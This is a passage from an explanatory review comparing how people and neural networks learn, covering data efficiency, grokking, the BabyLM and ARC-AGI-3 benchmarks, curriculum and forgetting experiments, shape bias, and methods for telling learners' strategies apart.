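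Data efficiency also depends on when researchers start counting. The 216 presentations exclude the networks' pretraining and the participants' earlier lives. The study thus shows that networks and adults who already have a great deal of visual experience can learn three new categories about equally quickly. This is compatible with a 2021 estimate by Emin Orhan, which Huber and colleagues cite, that networks learning from unlabelled images would need orders of magnitude more data than people to recognise realistic objects equally well.

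Huber and colleagues tested only image classifiers, with one set of objects and one set of training settings. They call for tests with other objects and settings, and with networks pretrained on more human-like data. No direct replication seems to have appeared.

### Grokking

Some networks generalise only long after they have memorised their training items, a pattern researchers call grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022 after training small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. One network trained on half of all the division problems possible with 97 numbers. It solved nearly all of them after fewer than 1,000 training steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Its generalisation lag would be close to 1 for most of that time. A researcher who stopped after 10,000 steps would have wrongly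 concluded that the network could only memorise.

One explanation is that many training methods also push weights towards zero. Memorising answers can require larger weights than a general procedure, so this pressure slowly favours the general procedure even when the network already answers the training examples correctly. A later section describes the procedure that researchers have since identified inside one such network.

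Grokking is harder to produce outside small artificial tasks. Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark obtained it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but they used unusually large starting weights and, in some cases, small training sets. Large language models train on much of their text only once or a few times, so they rarely keep training for long on items they have already memorised. Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou reported in 2025 that a model with 7 billion weights showed something similar to grokking during pretraining, at different times for different groups of texts. They looked for later improvement on separate benchmarks, which is a looser criterion than a sudden jump on new items of the same kind.

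Grokking shows that an early test can be misleading, but it is not a typical learning curve. The networks in Huber and colleagues' experiment trained for only 54 steps, far too few to reveal grokking.

### A child's words and a model's text

People appear to need far less data than neural networks to learn language. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. Current language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Even one trillion words is more than 10,000 times what a child hears by age 13.

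The BabyLM Challenge limits training data to 10 million or 100 million words in its two main tracks. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning systems in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The most consistent gains came from changes to network design, the training goal, text preparation and training settings.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the leading systems of the 2025 round. The best system on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and it changed how it chose those words during training. Other strong systems combined this exercise with predicting the next word. Hiding words can get more out of a small text, because the same sentence with a different word missing is a new exercise. The organisers ranked systems separately for language tasks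 and for resemblance to people. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces an additional track for 2026, covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

The limit on words makes the comparison with children look closer than it is. Models may go through the text ten times, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, and there is no limit on computation. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation. The text also differed from what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first round's material was plausible input for a child, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The results show that networks can learn a good deal of language from a small text if they train on it intensively, but they don't show that networks could learn as much from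 a child's experience.

Word counts also leave out what children gain from evolution, the senses and other people. Evolution may have supplied a structure that makes language easier to learn, and a little structure can replace a lot of data. The one-weight network described earlier learned to triple numbers from a single example because its design only allowed it to multiply. But evolution cannot have passed on anything like a trillion words' worth of facts. The human genome has about 3 billion letters with four possibilities each, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, the size of about 125 million words of plain text.

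Children can also see and touch the things people talk about. So far, networks have benefited little from comparable information. No entry in the 2024 round beat the organisers' own models in the track that combined text with images. The methods for combining the two may be poor, so this doesn't show that sight is unimportant for children. However, children born blind learn to speak, which suggests that sight cannot explain the whole gap.

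Conversation has not been an easy solution either. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither dialogue data nor a form of reward-based training inspired by child development was sufficient. These sources of information may still explain why children need fewer words, but experiments have not yet shown how much each contributes.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

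Claims about learning efficiency often rely on final scores. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes that language models mostly learn and generalise less efficiently than people in reasoning tasks. In one of the comparisons he reviews, models and people judged how one scientific sentence relates to another. The best model scored 77, non-experts 80 and experts 89. Many of the models he discusses are old, and these scores don't measure how much experience each learner needed to reach them.

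*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures this more directly by counting the actions a player needs to complete an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC puzzles, designed the games. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to discover both and then use them on increasingly difficult levels. The score for a level is:

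level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median for people who completed the level the first time they played the game. If it is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Models that need fewer actions than people get a small bonus, but no game can score more than 100%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, a model might match people on levels 1 and 2, take twice as many actions on level 3 and get no further. It would score (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%.

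The foundation kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed it, so its claim that people can solve all the games does not mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Scores on a set of 55 unpublished ARC Prize games rose quickly during 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give the latest figures. These vary with the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its record of earlier moves.

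| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When the model instead kept its reasoning and summarised old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With similar features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That setting presumably left little private reasoning to keep, so a better record of the game probably accounts for much of the improvement.

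A harness that keeps a model's reasoning is fairer for comparing the model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

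The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, accepts general settings available to every customer but not software built for the benchmark. In an early test that supports this distinction, a purpose-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, the model learns a new game from less experience than people do. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions even after models learned to solve the games.

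However, the measure counts only actions. A model can consider many possibilities before each move without lowering its score, whereas a person may find it easier to press a key and see what happens. Participants earned $5 for every game they solved but nothing extra for solving it in few moves. Thinking is expensive for the model. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while participants received about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

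Earlier experience matters here as it does for image classifiers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar ones. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are a reason to test models on games with an unfamiliar format before concluding that they learn quickly in general, though they don't prove that Anthropic targeted the benchmark.

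The visual format may also have contributed to people's early advantage. *DiG-bench* (2026) adapted five of the public games into short strings of text and did not find the step-count advantage that people have in the original games. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, so the text versions were not exact equivalents. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3.

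Even when people and models need similar numbers of actions, they may learn the game in different ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played. The players drew on prior knowledge, reasoned qualitatively and revised their ideas as they explored. GPT-6 Astra instead kept notes of exact coordinates, turn counts and sequences of operations, in a shorthand it had developed for the games.

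## Comparing the order of learning and the effect of teaching order

Two learners can have the same learning curve but learn the parts of a task in different orders, so researchers compare what people and networks learn first. They also change the curriculum, the order in which a learner sees the training examples, to test whether people and networks respond alike. A similar response is stronger evidence that they learn in similar ways than a matching order of learning is.

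### Words and grammar

Chang and Bergen (2022), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared when children and language models learn each of more than 600 common words. They counted a word as learned by children at the age when half of them say it, and by a model at the point in training when the word's surprisal had fallen halfway from the chance level to its lowest value.

Word frequency affected the models' learning far more than children's. Children say "ball" long before "the", even though they hear "the" more often. The models first learned how common each word is, then roughly which words follow which, and only later used wider context. Both children and models were slower to learn words that tend to occur in long sentences.

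The pattern held for three network designs, so the details of one design can't explain it. But all three learned from text alone, whereas a child who wants the ball has a reason to learn its name. The measures used for children and networks also differ, since a child may understand "the" well before saying it.

*Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) compared how 48 small GPT-2 models, trained from scratch, and 54 children between 18 months and six years old learn grammar. The models acquired skills in a consistent order, and some of their stages matched the children's. But even the skills the models mastered last began to improve in the first steps of training, so a "stage" in these models marks when a skill becomes reliable rather than when learning starts.

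These models are small by current standards, and the two studies are now most useful as examples of method. They also show why learning things in the same order is weak evidence of learning them in the same way. Almost any learner will master short sentences before nested clauses, because nested clauses are harder. An order that can't be predicted from difficulty, such as learning "ball" before "the", is more informative.

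### Children's performance on cognitive tasks

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that process pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, visual patterns with a missing piece, rotated shapes, and stories about what people believe and feel.

The relative difficulty of tasks was more similar to children's for more capable models, though still less similar than between two random halves of the children. All models scored close to chance on rotated shapes. Within a task, the items that were harder for children were only modestly more likely to be harder for models. In mathematics, for example, children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture.

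The comparison of errors seems to show something like development. In mathematics, sentence understanding and the stories, the largest models gave answers most like those of high-ability children, while the smallest models came closer to low-ability children, who were often younger. Tan and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over the options of children's share × ln(children's share / model's share)

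This measure rates a model that guesses as similar to children who also guess. Suppose 40% of low-ability children choose the right answer to an item and 20% choose each of the three wrong ones. A model that picks at random gives each option 25%, and its divergence is about 0.05. A model that is always right gives the wrong options a share of zero, which the study replaced with 10⁻¹² to avoid dividing by zero, so its divergence is about 15. A small model could therefore match low-ability children without sharing any of their misconceptions. Researchers can check for this by including a simulated guesser in the comparison.

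A small model is not an earlier stage of a large one, and all 22 models had finished training. Tan and colleagues knew of no prominent family of such models whose developers had released training checkpoints. The benchmark therefore compares finished models of different sizes with children of different abilities, and can't yet show whether a model acquires these abilities in the order that children do.

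### Five centuries of chess openings

Chess offers a long record of human learning. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) compared AlphaZero's preferred first moves during training with those in recorded human games since the 15th century.

Early human players overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later generations added other first moves. AlphaZero, by contrast, began by trying all first moves about equally and narrowed its choice as it trained. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between successive checkpoints and judged that the program learned what the pieces are worth before it learned to evaluate king safety.

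Much of the contrast in openings comes from different starting points. A network with random weights starts with no information about which first move is better, whereas people learn openings from other people and copy what is in fashion. The human record also covers a whole population over centuries, not one learner. A closer comparison would follow individual beginners who have never seen an opening book.

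### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks often lose an ability when they learn another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both abilities depend on the same weights, and training on the new one changes those weights without preserving the old one.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the output is w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂. Item A has inputs 1 and 1 and a target output of 2. Item B has inputs 1 and 0 and the same target. Training on A alone raises both weights to 1. Training on B then raises w₁ to 2 but leaves w₂ at 1, because B's second input is 0. The network now outputs 3 for A instead of 2.

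With weights of 2 and 0, the network would answer both items correctly, and it approaches those weights if training alternates between A and B. This is why developers usually shuffle their training data. Psychologists call a shuffled order "interleaved" or "mixed", and they call an order that covers one kind of item at a time "blocked".

### People who learn better in blocks

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, tested whether people also need mixed training. Participants saw pictures of trees and decided which to plant in two gardens. Points depended on leaf density in one garden and branch density in the other. A picture of the garden showed which rule applied, but participants had to discover both rules from the points they won or lost.

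Some participants practised one garden for a long time before moving on to the other (blocked training), while others switched between gardens at random. Flesch and colleagues found that people did better on a later test after blocked training, even though the test mixed the two gardens.

Standard networks show the opposite pattern. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained a small network on a simplified version of the task. It learned both rules perfectly from mixed training. After blocked training, it applied the second rule in both contexts, regardless of the input signal that marked the context. That signal had stayed constant while the network trained on each rule, so the network could learn the rule without using it.

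The 2023 study then changed the network in two ways. First, it made the context signal sluggish, so some of the previous trial's context carried over into the next. This causes confusion when contexts keep switching but not when they stay the same. Second, it added a Hebbian learning step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. This step linked each context to the units that carry the relevant feature, so the two rules came to use separate units. The altered network learned in blocks without forgetting and did worse with mixed training, as people do.

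The match shows that a network can learn better from blocked training, but not that brains use the same mechanisms, because the researchers designed these changes to reproduce a known human result. Dekker (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, using rules that learners had to combine. Training on one rule at a time helped people but not standard networks, though models built from separate modules were also sensitive to the order.

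However, Noh and colleagues found in 2016 that whether people learn better from blocks depends on the categories. When a single feature separated two categories, people learned better from blocks, by about 0.47 standard deviations. When they had to weigh two features against each other, they learned better from a mixed order, by about 0.33 standard deviations.

### One network with both preferences

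Psychologists have often explained the two preferences by proposing two learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that adjusts slowly by trial and error. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) shows that a single network can produce both preferences if it can learn from examples in its input as well as by changing its weights.

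One of their tasks came from an experiment in which people learned where coloured animals belong on a grid. The colour determined the column and the animal the row, or the other way round. In the first case, if the blue elephant is in column 3 and the red alligator in row 2, the blue alligator must be in column 3, row 2. People studied 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the other 16. After blocked training, 47 of 58 people (81%) generalised to the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) after mixed training. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 37 percentage points.

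By contrast, a network that learned only by changing its weights did well on the nine study examples in mixed order but forgot earlier ones in blocked order. It failed on the new combinations in both cases.

Russin and colleagues then trained a network on 12,000 other tasks of the same kind, with the examples for each task in its input. After freezing its weights, they gave it tasks it had not seen. It could now place new combinations correctly from the nine examples alone, and did better when the examples came in blocks.

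In the last step, they let the weights change again while the network worked on a new task. The size of the network's errors determined which kind of learning dominated. When a simple rule existed, the network inferred it from the examples in its input, so it made few errors and its weights hardly changed. In this case, blocked order worked better. When the researchers rotated the grid so that every change of colour or animal altered both coordinates, the network couldn't infer the rule. It made large errors and its weights changed a great deal. Mixed order then worked better because blocked training made the network forget. The same reversal appeared in a category task modelled on the one by Noh and colleagues, where it matches the human results. Nobody had yet tested people on the rotated grid, so the reversal there is a prediction.

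The same mechanism links quick learning to poor retention. When Russin and colleagues made it harder for the network to use the examples in its input, the network made more errors and learned more slowly. But the extra errors changed its weights more, and it later remembered the items better without the examples. In human studies, people who learn while holding a lot in memory also learn more slowly and remember more of what they learned.

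The network's preference for blocks came from the 12,000 tasks used to prepare it, all of which had simple rules and blocked examples. Further experiments confirmed that the choice of tasks determines whether the preference appears. The result therefore shows that one network can have both human preferences, but it does not explain why people have them. Two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, also generalised better from blocked examples, though nobody had chosen their training text to produce this preference. Russin and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned it from ordinary writing, which tends to keep related things together.

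### Teaching the rule before the exceptions

Blocked and mixed training differ in how often the task changes, but teachers also decide whether to start with the simple cases. Rubruck and colleagues studied this second choice with the bug task described earlier, in which six bugs follow a single-feature rule and two are exceptions.

The 207 participants completed five blocks of 48 trials. In the simple-to-complex group, the first block contained no exceptions, and the share of exceptions rose in equal steps to half of the trials in the last block. The complex-to-simple group had the same blocks in reverse order. For the third group, a quarter of the trials in every block were exceptions. All three groups saw each bug equally often overall. Each person's matched network learned from the same trials, with feedback after every one.

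The table shows which strategies people and networks followed in the final test, according to the fitted models.

| Strategy in the final test | Simple to complex | Constant mix | Complex to simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule plus exceptions, people | 65.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| Rule plus exceptions, networks | 51.4% | 41.3% | 29.2% |
| Rule only, people | 22.2% | 30.2% | 56.9% |
| Rule only, networks | 19.4% | 39.7% | 58.3% |
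| Anything else, people | 12.5% | 25.4% | 23.6% |
| Anything else, networks | 29.2% | 19.0% | 12.5% |

Starting with the rule helped both people and networks master the exceptions, and starting with many exceptions hurt both. Teaching order had about twice as large an effect on people. Their share of full solutions differed by 46 percentage points between the best and worst curriculum, compared with 22 points for networks.

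People and the networks also followed similar learning paths. With a constant mix, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that many were applying the rule to the exceptions. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell below chance before it recovered. Of the people who were following the rule in one block, 30.4% had the full strategy in the next, compared with 11.5% of those who were doing anything else.

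### Why a simple rule gets in the way

Rubruck and colleagues explain these results by what happens inside the network. The network starts with very small weights and first learns whatever reduces its errors most, which is the wing rule. Its internal units come to respond to the wings and hardly at all to the body or antennae, which the network needs for the exceptions. Gradient descent changes a connection in proportion to the signals that pass through it, so features that produce almost no activity also produce almost no learning.

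On this account, the simple-to-complex curriculum works by helping learners use the features they had neglected. After the network has learned the rule, more and more exceptions produce errors that it can correct only by using those features.

To test this, the researchers measured how many independent directions the network's internal activity varies in, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

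The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 2 if it is split equally between two. At the end of training, it averaged 2.37 with the simple-to-complex curriculum and 2.27 with the constant mix. The difference is small, but across all networks, those with higher ratios tended to be more accurate on exceptions (correlation 0.70). The curriculum moved the two exceptions further apart in the network's internal activity but did not clearly change how well the network separated the categories for the other bugs.

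If this account is right, the curriculum should help people more when they have just practised a single-feature rule, because they have more to unlearn. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to sort other bugs, half using only one feature and the rest combining two.

The curriculum raised the share of people with the full strategy in the last training block from 41.7% to 78.8% after single-feature practice, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. It also helped networks more after single-feature practice, improving their accuracy on exceptions in the final test by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points after two-feature practice. When the researchers fixed the connections leading into the network's middle layer, so that practice could not narrow that layer's activity, the benefit was about 11 points after either kind of practice. This supports their explanation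 for networks, although the fixed networks also started with much larger weights.

The evidence in people is indirect. The researchers used response times to estimate how strongly each person attended to the relevant feature during single-feature practice. People who attended to it more benefited more from the curriculum, but they may also have differed in other ways.

### How much the resemblance proves

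The networks matched people closely in the first experiment partly because they were fitted to human accuracy. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and internal noise, added a lapse rate, and kept the version whose accuracy came closest to people's across all three curricula. In that version, the networks answered at random on 30% of trials. The strategy classification uses the same kinds of answers, so similar accuracy also makes the shares of people and networks assigned to each strategy more similar.

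Even after fitting, the networks matched people only loosely. The share of networks following a given strategy differed from the share of people by 9.1 percentage points on average. Assigning networks to the three curricula at random raised the average difference only to 12.0 points. The last two rows of the table even show opposite patterns. Few people but many networks ended up without either main strategy after the simple-to-complex curriculum.

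Other results depend less on the fit. The simple-to-complex curriculum improved networks' performance on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations, so the benefit didn't come from choosing the most human-like combination. In the second experiment, the researchers kept the earlier settings and fitted only two new lapse rates, neither of which was fitted to the effect they were testing. This makes the second experiment better evidence of a shared principle than the similar curves in the first.

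The test also came right after blocks with very different numbers of exceptions, so recent practice could have influenced the results. When every network got another 48 trials with the constant mix, the benefit of the simple-to-complex curriculum shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points, and the harm from the complex-to-simple curriculum disappeared. Networks, unlike people, had also lost a little accuracy on rule-following bugs after the simple-to-complex curriculum, and that loss disappeared too. People did not get the extra block, so it is unclear whether those who started with exceptions had forgotten them for good or would have recovered them as quickly as the networks did.

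### When old knowledge helps and when it interferes

If forgetting comes from shared weights, it should be worst when two tasks are similar enough to use the same weights but require different answers. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) tested this in people and in networks trained on the same trials.

Learners had to remember where six plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. A plant's winter position was always a fixed angle from its summer position, for example 120° clockwise. Learners then moved on to six new plants, for which the angle was the same or differed by 30° or 180°. Finally, they returned to the first six plants and got feedback only on the summer positions.

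When the angle changed by 30°, networks learned the new plants quickly but then applied the new angle to the old plants as well. When it changed by 180°, they learned the new plants more slowly but still applied the old angle to the old ones. The networks represented similar tasks along the same directions of activity and dissimilar tasks along separate ones. People also adapted faster to a similar angle but were more likely to misapply it to the old plants. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) also reports interference between similar but not identical tasks, in both a network and the human brain.

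Of the 80 people in the 30° group who had learned the second task, 38 applied the new angle to the old plants and 42 returned to the old angle. Holton and colleagues call the first type lumpers and the second splitters. They defined the types by this interference, but lumpers also lost less accuracy when the new plants appeared (6 percentage points against 21) and did better on a plant whose winter position they had never been told (81% against 69%). Splitters were better at remembering individual summer positions.

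Starting a network with larger weights turned it from a lumper into something like a splitter. Networks that started with small weights always applied the new angle to the old plants, while those that started with large weights did so only about 20% of the time. But these large-weight networks also generalised worse, as the human splitters did.

The human and network errors may still have different causes. In the network, training has overwritten the weights that produced the old angle. A person who uses the new angle may remember the old one but assume that the most recent rule applies everywhere, since nobody tells them otherwise. Researchers could test this by reminding participants which plants came first and seeing whether they go back to the old angle. If they did, it would mean they had remembered the old angle but not used it.

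### Differences that depend on the training method

Catastrophic forgetting in these experiments varied with the starting weights, the treatment of the context signal, the similarity of the tasks and the opportunity to learn in context. The need for mixed training therefore comes from a common training method, in which errors gradually adjust weights that several tasks share, rather than from networks as such. People can have similar trouble, as Holton's lumpers show.

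People and networks share a bias towards simple rules, at least in the bug task. The bias also depends on training, because small starting weights encourage it in networks and earlier practice can strengthen it in both networks and people.

The models' dependence on word frequency is more likely to be a lasting difference, since it appeared in three network designs. But all three were trained to predict words in written text. To attribute the difference to the networks themselves, researchers would have to train them on something closer to a child's experience and find that they still learn "the" before "ball".

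## Choosing test items that tell strategies apart

When several strategies fit a learner's answers equally well, researchers need diagnostic items, on which the strategies lead to different answers. More items like the ones already used won't show which strategy the learner uses. To find diagnostic items, researchers work out each strategy's answer to many possible items, then test the learner on those where the answers differ.

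For example, in the ConceptARC puzzle about a row of colours, the intended rule returns the middle colour, while Claude Sonnet 4's rule returns the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often, or the only such number if there is just one.

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 6 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 2 7 | 2 | 5 |

Only the third row helps tell the strategies apart. If a learner lapses on 20% of items and picks one of the three colours at random when it does, the probability that it gives the answer its strategy predicts is about 0.867, and the probability of each of the other two answers is about 0.067. An answer of 2 on the third row therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the middle rule by 13, and three such answers on similar rows multiply them by about 2,200. Adding more rows like the first two would leave the odds unchanged.

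The third row also works well because each rule predicts a particular answer. If one strategy only predicted that the learner would fail, many other causes could produce the same result.

### Why ordinary test sets miss shortcuts

Developers usually build a test set by holding back part of the data they collected for training, so any accidental pattern in the data appears in both parts. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, for example, would score well on new photographs from the same collection. A high score on these items shows that a strategy works on more items from the same source, but not that it uses the feature the test was meant to measure.

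Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a network that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its top five labels included the right one 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless. When trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network scored 10.0% and ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. A good score on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises shapes, because it can label many of them correctly from small patches of texture.

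### Shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues first compared people and networks on silhouettes and outlines, where the networks did much worse. This could have been because the networks relied on texture, or because they had trained on photographs and did badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

The researchers therefore made pictures for which the two strategies lead to different answers, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all the networks had classified correctly when shown separately. They told people that there was no right or wrong answer, although asking for an "object category" may have suggested going by shape.

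The result is a shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives 22 shape answers, 66 texture answers and 12 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 22 / 88 = 25%. This calculation leaves out the 12 other answers, so researchers should report them separately. A learner with 4 shape answers, 1 texture answer and 95 others would have a shape bias of 80%, although it recognised almost nothing.

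People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs, its shape bias rose to 81%. The same network design can therefore learn to prefer either texture or shape, depending on whether its training photographs allow it to rely on texture.

Later papers question what shape bias measures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that some of the textures contain outlines of the object they came from, so a "texture" answer may partly depend on shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and left it only on the object. This raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had, though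 it should have made little difference if shape bias measured only how well a network processes shape. A higher score can therefore mean that a network relies less on background texture, without recognising shapes any better.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image classifiers still mostly followed texture, as networks did in 2018, while classifiers whose training also used language shifted clearly towards shape. That test used a small collection of pictures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks also come to rely on shape when their training imitates the development of human vision. There seem to be no comparable measurements for the leading vision-language models of 2026, so we cannot assume the old figures apply to them.

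### Right answers with unintended rules

A puzzle with only a few examples often allows several rules, so Beger and colleagues sorted the rules that models and people stated into three classes: intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, and incorrect. Four of the researchers independently classified 192 rules, and their average agreement was 84.8%.

Of o3's right answers, 20.9% came with an unintended rule and 6.3% with an incorrect one, so about 27% lacked the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar total, and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 19%. The total for people was 7%, or 9% if we leave out the answers whose rules nobody could classify, so unclear human rules explain little of the difference between people and the models.

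In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Overlapping often leaves gaps in the lower shape, so this worked on the examples and would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. Only a new grid in which the bottom shape was not the sparsest would have distinguished the two strategies.

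Beger and colleagues also gave the models the puzzles as pictures, the format people had used. With pictures, the models often found the intended rule but produced the wrong grid.

| Model, puzzles shown as pictures | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Many of the models' wrong grids came from misjudging a grid's size or an object's position. The scores alone therefore understate how many puzzles the models understood.

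The pictures also help test whether the models' unintended rules came from seeing colours as numbers. For o3, the share of right answers with an unintended rule hardly changed, at 19.3%. For Gemini, it fell from 19.7% to 3.6%, but the lower figure is based on only 28 right answers. The models could also run programs, which may have let them turn the pictures back into numbers, so the test does not settle the question.

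In a preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the numbers in ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &. The model's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the first ARC collection and from 23% to 15% on the harder second one. A learner that treats the numbers as arbitrary labels should do equally well with symbols. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had become too dependent on the usual numbers. However, the symbols may also have been harder to process because grids of symbols are unfamiliar. A row such as 5 2 7 avoids this problem because it keeps the usual format and the two rules still predict different answers.

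When researchers don't know which unintended rules to look for, they can test the same rule on many new inputs. An unintended rule that gives the right answer on 70% of inputs has a 34% chance of passing three independent tests (0.7³) but only a 3% chance of passing ten (0.7¹⁰). *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used this approach, generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each and giving them to several models with public weights. The best model solved 63.5% of the individual inputs, but every model solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

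Some of these failures may be slips. A model that has found the right rule but misapplies it to 5% of inputs will get all ten inputs right only about 60% of the time. To distinguish slips from an unintended rule, researchers can check whether the errors are scattered or occur on the inputs where a particular wrong rule would fail.

### Is a stated rule the rule a model used?

The models' grids usually followed from their stated rules, but a model could produce a grid in another way and then write a rule that fits it. One language model's explanation of how it adds two numbers was false, as the next section describes.

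The models' stated rules also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and its rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids. The overall share of rules in each class stayed stable, so these shares describe how a model tends to respond, but a single stated rule is weak evidence of how the model will solve that puzzle next time.

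A stated rule is most useful as a hypothesis. Researchers can work out what it predicts for a new item, then give the model that item without asking for a rule. If Claude answers 5 on the row 5 2 7, its earlier statement becomes much more credible. The same check is useful with people, since they too can come up with explanations after they answer.

### Predicting errors from the training goal

Researchers can also find diagnostic items by considering what a learner was trained to do. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues start from the problem a language model has to solve, which depends on its training task, training text and design. Because pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, they expected models to do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where the answer's likelihood should not matter.

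One such task is the rot-13 code, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Decoding an ordinary sentence takes the same steps as decoding the same words in a scrambled order. A learner that only follows the steps should do equally well on both, but one that also relies on how likely the text is should make more errors on the scrambled version, and some of its errors should turn the message into more ordinary English.

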